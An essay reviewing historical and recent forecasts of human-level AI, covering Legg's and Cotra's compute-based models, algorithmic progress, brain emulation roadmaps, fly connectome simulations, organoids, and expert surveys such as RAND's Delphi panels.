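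Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, read Kurzweil's book around 2001 and took from it the more general lesson that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that improved with more of each would become more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Legg's forecast has barely changed since. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving it unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average, barring something like a nuclear war. In an interview that year he gave a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050.

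Unlike Kurzweil's, Legg's argument doesn't require a precise figure for the brain's computing power, and it gives a reason to expect software to follow hardware. It doesn't establish how quickly, so the particular year still comes from Legg's judgement.

### Counting the cost of training

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for the work of finding that program in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a neural network that could transform the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Training is a search for a program, so the work of finding the software can be measured in computation, as the hardware is.

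Ajeya Cotra took 10¹⁵ operations per second as a central estimate for the brain. One possible comparison is with a person growing up. A brain does roughly 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, which is about 10⁹ seconds, and perhaps a machine could learn as much from a similar amount of computation. But a baby's brain isn't a blank network, because evolution has already shaped it. Another comparison therefore adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, which gives about 10⁴¹ operations.

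These two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or more than 56 doublings, which would take about 113 years at one doubling every two years. The rule about a thousandfold error is therefore much less reassuring here, because the uncertainty about training is so much larger than the uncertainty about a brain's speed.

Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between. For these she assumed a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and estimated how much training it would need from the way existing networks improved with data. Then she projected the falling price of computation, growing budgets, and better algorithms that would reduce the amount of computation needed. This gave her a probability for each year, with a 50 percent chance by about 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to 2040.

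The model's assumptions are much more explicit than those of its predecessors, so a critic can change one and see how the date moves. The date turned out to depend heavily on the assumed rate at which algorithms improve.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight and took its age as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. The problem had been open for 153 years, and the proof came in the fourteenth year after that. If 2012 was a random moment in the time the problem would stay open, a rough estimate of the chance of a proof within fourteen years is 14 in 167, or about 8 percent.

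Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he discovered it "working with Claude", the company's AI model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it, including some that third parties wrote in other programming languages.

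Some of the work looks like repetitive labour on a scale that no person could manage. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and summarises a Quanta account of months of repeated attempts that Alpöge guided with his own expertise. But the proof also needed ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then moved to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, which most mathematicians would call an insight if it had come from a colleague.

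Armstrong and Sotala were still right that insight is hard to forecast. No one in 2012 could have predicted from a graph of computing power that a proof would arrive in November 2026. But the proof weakens the idea that insights must arrive at the pace of human inspiration. If machines can look for ideas, more computing power allows more attempts, and the search for an insight becomes somewhat more like grind.

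One success is not enough to work out a rate, however, without knowing how many equally hard problems people attacked in the same way and failed to solve. OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt, but a list of results leaves out the failures. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because Lean can confirm that a search has succeeded, while nobody has a checker that can recognise the missing insight for a mind.

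### Better algorithms or more chips

AI progress since 2020 allows a more direct test of the hardware premise, because researchers have tried to separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of more computing. They usually estimate how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to the same level. This improvement is usually called "algorithmic progress", which is slightly misleading because some of it comes from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates about sixfold a year.

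With a sixfold gain each year, the computation needed for training halves about every four and a half months. In 2020, Cotra had assumed that it would halve every two to three years. Over six years, a halving time of two and a half years cuts the computation about fivefold, while a sixfold annual gain cuts it almost 47,000-fold, a difference of about 13 doublings. Putting this figure straight into her model would be a mistake, because a gain on today's benchmarks may not bring a transformative system closer by the same factor, and Ho and colleagues' rate may not hold for all six years. But an error of anything near this size would move her date by well over a decade.

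Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, noted that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

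By Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing power, 10²⁶ operations is only about as much computation as a hundred human upbringings. It is 10¹⁵ times less than her figure for evolution. Anyone who thought a machine would have to repeat evolution's search before it could do original mathematics greatly overestimated the computation required.

Hardware still matters. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. The contributions of hardware and algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many new algorithms help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times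 as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with only the smaller computer might reasonably have dropped the idea. This supports Legg's version of the premise, in which abundant computing leads people to algorithms that exploit it. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress to algorithms, but counts computing for experiments as one of the inputs to algorithmic progress.

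Progress has also sped up, which a steady hardware curve doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in about April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks by reinforcing its successful attempts. A later Epoch AI report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

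Forecasters can now use measures other than chip counts, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan's article includes a graph of this loss, which researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be at that point. Loss is a closer measure of ability than operations per second. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming, so it would miss at least part of the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

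### The dates now coming due

Someone who in 1990 or 2000 expected machines to do serious intellectual work in the 2020s has been much more accurate than most people who thought this was centuries away. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof and proofs that separate major algebraic complexity classes among the results from ten days in November. Human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

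Moravec deserves credit for his hardware forecast and for insisting that AI researchers had been short of computing power. If a computer passes Kurzweil's test by 2029, it will not have done so in the way he expected, because today's systems learned mostly from text and practice, without anyone first working out the brain's methods. His hardware estimate was also off by enough that, on his own reasoning, the machines should have come later. That error may be offset by another, since the programs turned out to need neither a $1,000 computer with the power he specified nor a finished map of the brain.

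Legg has the best claim to have been right for the right reasons. He expected that growth in computing power and data would favor algorithms that scale, and it did. His date, 2028, is still more than a year away and was only the middle of a wide distribution. He has also spent most of the years since his forecast at a company trying to build such a machine, which gave him more information than an outsider and more reason to stay optimistic.

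The agreement between these forecasters adds little evidence for their dates, even though their brain estimates differ by a factor of up to 20,000 and their dates by only a decade or two. Farmer and Belin relied on Moravec, and Legg took his starting point from Kurzweil. The dates are also closer together because they depend on the logarithm of the brain estimates, and because each forecaster could choose between a supercomputer and a cheap computer.

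In 2020, Cotra asked a better question than any of the other forecasters, but her date now looks the least accurate. She has since changed her mind a good deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has probably already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on whether AI systems that speed up research will keep speeding it up, not on the brain's operations per second. There is far less past data on this kind of acceleration than Moravec had on computers.

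## Dates for minds that are evolved, copied from brains or grown from cells

A forecast of when the hardware will be ready leaves open where the program will come from. The early AI researchers expected to write it themselves. Others hoped to get a mind without designing one, by educating a simple machine, evolving its circuits, copying a brain or growing neurons in a dish.

### Turing's child machine

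Alan Turing came to one of these methods after estimating how long it would take to write the program by hand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate could finish the job in fifty years if they never threw anything away, but he wanted a faster method.

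Turing's solution was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, and would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil. Turing compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the search to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who sees a weakness can think of a way to fix it.

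Turing thought that by about 2000, computers with about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of memory could be programmed so that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling machine from person after five minutes. Home computers commonly had that much memory by then, but nobody had such a program.

A child machine turned out to be feasible, and today's neural networks follow Turing's plan in several ways. The code that sets up and trains a network is short compared with what the network learns, developers use rewards in reinforcement learning, and they understand only part of what happens inside the trained network. Turing was furthest off about the amount of education. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. They also start with text written for adults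 instead of following anything like a school curriculum.

### De Garis's billion neurons by 2001

Hugo de Garis, who led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, wanted to evolve the circuits of an artificial brain. *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (de Garis, 1996) gives 2001 as the target date for building one with a billion neurons. It would control a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours, or perhaps a household cleaning robot.

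His neurons lived in a cellular automaton, a grid like the one von Neumann used for his self-reproducing machine. A circuit developed in two phases:

1. A string of instructions, such as "extend", "turn left" or "split", travelled down a trail of cells and made the trail grow. Where trails collided, they could form synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. The finished network carried signals, and a program scored how well it did some job.

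A genetic algorithm then varied the instruction strings that had produced the best scores, and the process started again. De Garis argued that a circuit's complexity didn't matter as long as the scores kept rising, so evolution could produce circuits too complicated for anyone to design. He had some reason for optimism, because almost every network he had tried to evolve in earlier work had succeeded. Together, those networks made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn, peck at food and mate.

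The tests in the cellular automaton were much more modest. De Garis evolved networks that produced a constant signal or a regular oscillation, or that measured the velocity of a line moving across 16 detector cells. Even this took a lot of design, since he had to write the rules for how trails grow and collide, 11,000 for the two-dimensional version and more than 140,000 for the three-dimensional one.

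De Garis argued from hardware that his date was feasible. Growing and testing a network of four neurons took 6.6 minutes on a workstation, so 100 generations of ten networks took 4.6 days. He assumed that the time would increase in proportion to the number of neurons. He also assumed that electronics would double in both speed and density every two years, and multiplied the two gains over eight years to get machines 256 times as powerful. He concluded that a hundred of these machines could evolve a billion neurons in about two months.

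But he was writing in December 1995, only six years before the end of 2001. Doubling every year for six years gives a factor of 64, which raises the two months to about eight months. This mistake matters less than the assumption that a brain is just a very large number of small circuits. De Garis did warn that his times were lower bounds, because they left out human thinking time and the work of adding new behaviours to a brain that already had some.

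In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, an abstract for a 1997 talk, de Garis reported circuits with 10 million neurons and expected to reach his target of a billion on time. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, reports that the machine his group then developed could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in about a second and hold up to 40 million neurons. The titles of two papers from 2000, listed on the bibliography site researchr, give 75 million, or 7.5 percent of the target.

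These figures describe how many neurons the machine could hold, not whether they would work as a brain. Bioprocess Online (January 1999) reported that the developers couldn't predict how the machine would perform when they linked it to the kitten. Evolution designed the modules, but the researchers still had to specify what each one should do and how they fitted together. No billion-neuron brain had appeared by the end of 2001.

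### The roadmap for copying a brain

Whole brain emulation avoids this difficulty by copying an arrangement that already works. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote the standard roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They divided the work into three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them. Most workshop participants thought this would require a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
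2. **Reconstruction.** Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, identifies the types of cell and estimates how each part responds to signals.
3. **Simulation.** A computer updates all the parts from moment to moment and exchanges signals with a simulated body in a simulated environment.

Copying a brain requires a complete inventory of its parts and the rules by which they affect one another, but not an understanding of why it is wired as it is. The method also requires that details below some level not matter. If a brain's behaviour depended on the position of every molecule, copying it would be hopeless in practice.

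Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a computer could run a human brain at different levels of detail for $1 million.

| What the simulation includes | Operations per second | Earliest year, from ordinary computers | Earliest year, from supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
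| Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

A budget of $1 billion would make the dates about 19 years earlier for ordinary computers and 11 years earlier for supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if simulating brains at the electrical level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

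The dates in the supercomputer column should all be about seven years later. The column starts from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million, not $1 million, and at the table's growth rate that hundredfold difference takes about seven years to close. A more basic problem is that the table covers only simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom had no comparable trends for large-scale scanning or for working out what a neuron does from an image of it, and they said this work was the hardest to forecast.

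The roadmap is much clearer about the milestones, which are emulations of a worm, an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. For the insect or snail, it proposes training the animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers the training.

Six years later, Sandberg (2014) tried to include all the stages in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He drew random values for the necessary level of detail, the budget, the growth of computing power and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take, and repeated this 100,000 times. Among the runs where emulation arrived, 25 percent had it by 2053, 50 percent by 2064 and 75 percent by 2080. Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When he used another set of data on computing power, neuroscience arrived last in 51 percent of cases.

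So we can't tell from the model what the bottleneck is. Sandberg admits that its inputs are largely his own guesses and says that there is probably no way to estimate progress on an open-ended scientific problem like interpreting scans. The model is still useful, because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the date changes.

### Markram's ten years

The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain in great detail, made a much bolder forecast. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* excerpts the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's account of a 2009 lecture in which Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years.

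Later that year Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain, and Markram sent IBM an angry letter. Modha's network had roughly as many neurons as a cat's cortex, but nobody had mapped the wiring of a cat's brain. Markram's own promise had the same problem. In 2009 the only adult animal whose nervous system had been completely mapped was *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons.

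In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which took up Markram's goal and was supposed to cost about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and management. After a mediator largely agreed with them, the project replaced its leadership, including Markram, and moved towards building shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced detailed atlases of the human brain and a computing platform for neuroscientists, but no simulated human brain.

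Blue Brain's best-known result came in 2015, four years before Markram's deadline, when he and his colleagues simulated about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice. They had to infer most of the connections from statistical rules. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons as they simulated.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips (Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*). The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. This fulfils Markram's forecast, five years late, if a simulated human brain only needs the right number of neurons,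 but not at all if it has to do what a brain does.

### Complete maps of the fly

Mapping has gone much better. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. According to the Chinese news report 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a complete map of a male's central nervous system followed in September 2026. This map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace signals from the brain to the legs.

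Such maps take a lot of work, mostly because people have to correct the software's mistakes. Proofreading the female fly's brain map took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that the male map, with about 166,700 neurons, took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading. Within two days of the male map's publication, a graduate student had used GPT-6 Astra to connect it to a fly in the video game Minecraft.

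A wiring map shows how many synapses connect one neuron to another. As Mineault explains, it leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long signals take and how each neuron responds to its inputs. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps in the simplest way, by giving every neuron the same properties and using a single number, found by trial and error, to convert synapse counts into strengths. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network much as it does in a feeding fly. The success of such a crude model is good evidence that wiring determines a lot of what a fly does. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was inactive, and that the model couldn't fly, socialise or learn.

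In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the female fly brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model can't form memories because its connections are fixed. It would therefore fail the roadmap's test of a trained animal.

Walking is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues attached the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very realistically, but worms have no legs, so the walking came from the training. Mineault similarly criticizes many of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026 for putting so much trainable software around the wiring map that the map hardly matters.

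A better test is to compare neural activity in the model with activity in a living fly. Xu's report describes a model from the Janelia research campus that connects the map to each of a fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of touch-sensitive bristles and other receptors. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to turn, a group of neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons directly also made the digital fly turn.

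### What emulators expect now

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since the 2008 roadmap. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell. The best recordings covered about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch every signal.

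This explains why the worm, whose map dates from 1986, still has no convincing digital copy. Scanning uses dead tissue and can take years, but activity has to be recorded in a living animal, which is difficult because worms move. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to limit large simulations. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) says that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Memory shortages still slow simulations of large brains, but more memory wouldn't provide measurements of synapse strength.

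Schons gives dates for three kinds of brain:

| Brain | Expected date | Expected cost | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | In three to eight years | About $100 million | None stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten more years and ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years and ten times the cost |

Schons calls the figures for mice and humans optimistic and makes them conditional on success with a smaller brain. With the extra years, the human date could fall anywhere up to the end of the century. The cost also assumes that prices will keep falling. He estimates elsewhere that a first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion if the expected price of a mouse map were scaled up. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so even a successful one in the 2040s wouldn't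 be a copy of a particular person.

The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also reports that expert estimates for a human emulation start in the mid-2040s and generally refer to a few seconds of simulation. Faster AI might help, but Schons doubts it would shorten the whole process much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast anyone can prepare and scan tissue.

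### Neurons in a dish

Cultured neurons already behave like neurons, so researchers don't need to reconstruct them. The difficulty is getting them to perform a task. In 2022 Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs and his colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity. They connected the chip to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. The ball's position determined which electrodes stimulated the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. Rallies grew longer over 20-minute sessions, while cultures that received no feedback didn't improve.

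The improvement was real but small, and the cells still played badly. The paper's title called them sentient, which other neuroscientists disputed in a published reply. The experiment shows that feedback can change a culture's behavior within minutes. It doesn't indicate how a culture could learn a second game, let alone become a mind.

Brain organoids are small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells. In 2023 Hongwei Cai and colleagues at Indiana University used one to help identify speakers. They converted 240 recordings of eight people pronouncing Japanese vowels into electrical pulses for the organoid, and trained an ordinary algorithm to identify the speaker from its response. Accuracy rose from about 51 percent to 78 percent over two days of training, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The organoid contributed to the result, but conventional software does this task much better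 without one.

The people who make organoids are cautious about dates. Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University, who promotes "organoid intelligence", said in 2023 that it would take decades to produce something comparable to any type of computer. Typical organoids had about 50,000 cells, and he and his colleagues wanted 10 million. If an organoid grows too large, the cells in its middle die because it has no blood vessels. Even an organoid with 10 million cells would have only a seventh as many cells as a mouse's brain has neurons, and it would lack a mouse's senses, body and upbringing. Hartung was also forecasting a useful device, which might never be anything like a mind.

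### Whether one milestone brings the next closer

Milestones help a forecaster only if reaching one makes the next easier to reach or to date. Anyone could check De Garis's neuron count, but raising it from 10 million to 75 million didn't bring his robot kitten any closer. Organoid researchers can count cells too, but nobody knows what a ball of 10 million cells should be able to do that one of 50,000 can't.

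In brain mapping, progress on one animal has clearly brought the next closer. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million might be enough. One reason is a Google program that cuts proofreading about eightyfold. It was trained to recognize neurons using thousands of reconstructions from earlier maps that people had already checked.

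The forecast date for human brain emulation has stayed about the same, unlike Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine, which kept moving later. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and in 2026 Schons's optimistic date is still the late 2040s. But Sandberg and Bostrom also saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, and eighteen years later Schons puts a good emulation of a fly or fish three to eight years away. If both of Schons's dates are right, researchers will have roughly fifteen to twenty years to get from a fly to a human brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

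Trained networks have had the most useful milestones because developers can test each new model on the same tasks as the last one and find out within months whether more training helped. Those results have changed forecasts, including Cotra's. An emulated fly that remembered what the original fly had learned would be a comparable result for brain copying. It would give forecasters their first evidence of how long it takes to get from a map of a brain to a working emulation.

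## Dates collected from panels and surveys of experts

Most of the forecasters discussed so far worked out their own dates. Another method is to ask many experts and combine their answers, in the hope that individual errors will partly cancel out. This produces a date even when nobody knows how to calculate one. But the experts' answers still depend on premises about whether the goal is possible, how it will be reached and how fast work will progress, and many surveys collect only the dates.

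### RAND's panels of 1964

The 1964 panel that forecast artificial life was part of a study at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method to try to forecast up to fifty years ahead, and published the results as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They do not meet, which is supposed to protect them from persuasive speakers and from the temptation to defend an opinion they have already stated in public.

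Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of these worked at RAND and seven more were its consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel's work went like this:

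1. The panellists suggested inventions and discoveries that the world needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced these to 49 items.
2. For each item, every panellist divided 100 percent among several periods. Gordon and Helmer used the answers to find the year by which that person gave the item an even chance.
3. Gordon and Helmer announced where the panel agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. They also reworded items that seemed ambiguous.
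4. The panellists saw the majority's view and the minority's reasons, and gave their final dates.

The published date for each item is the median of the years by which panellists gave it an even chance of happening. The report also gives the lower and upper quartiles, and the middle half of the panel's answers lie between them.

One item was the "creation of a primitive form of artificial life", at least in the form of self-replicating molecules. The report lists items in order of date and puts this one between fusion power (1986) and limited weather control (1990), so its median was between those years. The report shows the quartiles only as a bar on a chart, but Gordon and Helmer write that when the median was *x* years away, the quartiles were on average about two-thirds of *x* and five-thirds of *x* away. For a median of 1988, that would mean quartiles of 1980 and 2004.

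Chemists made simple self-copying molecules in the 1980s, so the forecast was good if such molecules count as primitive life, but far too early if artificial life means a cell. The study's breakdown of its panellists by profession has 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and 5 writers, but no category for biologists.

Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90 percent confident that each event would happen. For events they gave a 50 percent chance of happening by 2000, the 90 percent year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent year. The ratio would be 3.3 if an event had the same chance of happening every year, so the panellists thought they knew the timing fairly well. That confidence is reasonable for something that needs only steady work, but artificial life probably needed insight too.

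### A machine with an IQ of 150

The automation panel first considered "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The upper quartile of its forecasts was "never", so at least about a quarter of the panel thought this wouldn't happen. The science panel considered the same item and agreed that it was decades away, if it ever came.

Gordon and Helmer then replaced it with a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median date became 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

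Gordon and Helmer present this as a successful rewording. The later versions are certainly easier to check, but they describe a much less impressive machine, since a computer could pass an IQ test without being more intelligent than the people around it. In their summary of the world of 2000, Gordon and Helmer wrote only that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", so a reader wouldn't know that the panel had been thinking of a printed test.

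### Personality drugs and the effect of wording

An item about drugs moved even further.

| Wording | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Popular use of personality-control drugs | 2050 | 1984 and 2050 |
| Widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions | 2000 | 1980 and 2033 |
| The same, not counting alcohol, for the purpose of changing specific personality traits | 1983 | 1980 and 2000 |

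After Gordon and Helmer made their question about drug use more precise, the median date moved fifty years earlier, then another seventeen years earlier after the next round. This is odd because the second version seems to require more, since people must accept the drugs as well as use them. Some panellists had presumably imagined something more exotic when they answered the first version.

Gordon and Helmer warned that the sample in this example was small and that the panel had changed between rounds. They could only conjecture that the clearer wording had narrowed the range, and they were even less sure that it had moved the median. By the last round the panellists had also seen the majority's date and the objections to it, so nobody can separate the effect of the wording from that of the feedback.

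### Whether Delphi produces real agreement

When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. Some of this narrowing may have happened because different people were answering, rather than because experts were learning from one another. In the automation panel, 42 percent of participants answered only one of the four questionnaires, and just 15 percent answered all four.

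The panelists' agreement may also have come from conformity. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that feedback puts people under mild, anonymous social pressure. Ten years later, their RAND colleague Sackman was much harsher in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). He examined about 150 Delphi studies and objected to "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also found considerable evidence that experts' and laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable. He wanted institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it, although he admitted that he hadn't proved most of its results wrong.

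In later RAND experiments, which used questions with known answers, groups whose first answers were closer together tended to be more accurate. This is some evidence for trusting agreement in the first round, before anyone has seen the group's answers. It is weaker evidence for trusting agreement in the fourth round, which the procedure itself helps to create. Questions with known answers are also an easier test than predicting the date of the first thinking machine, because some people partly remember the answers.

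Feedback didn't always bring experts to agreement. Two panels estimated when a direct link between a brain and a computer would extend a person's intelligence. The science panel's median date was 2020, with quartiles of 1990 and "never". The automation panel's was 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600.

### Michie's survey of 1972

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran what seems to be the first survey about human-level AI. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), he polled attendees of a lecture series at University College London. Of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later.

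The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, which counts 63 respondents, notes that the survey doesn't appear to have offered any option between 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected 30 years would have had to choose one or the other, so a form with more options could have produced an earlier median. These researchers were still clearly more cautious than Simon, Good and Minsky had been in print.

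Michie's question did not specify whether a single laboratory machine would count. In a Delphi study of AI experts, Firschein et al. (1973) dealt with a similar problem by asking for two dates for each hypothetical product, one for a prototype and one for a commercial version.

### How a survey turns many answers into one date

The best-known modern surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. For the 2016 survey, researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts repeated the survey with larger groups in 2022 and 2023.

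The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three points on a curve. AI Impacts uses two versions of the question. Some people give the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and others give the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years.
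2. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, which gives that person's probability for every year.
3. For each year, they average everyone's probabilities.
4. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

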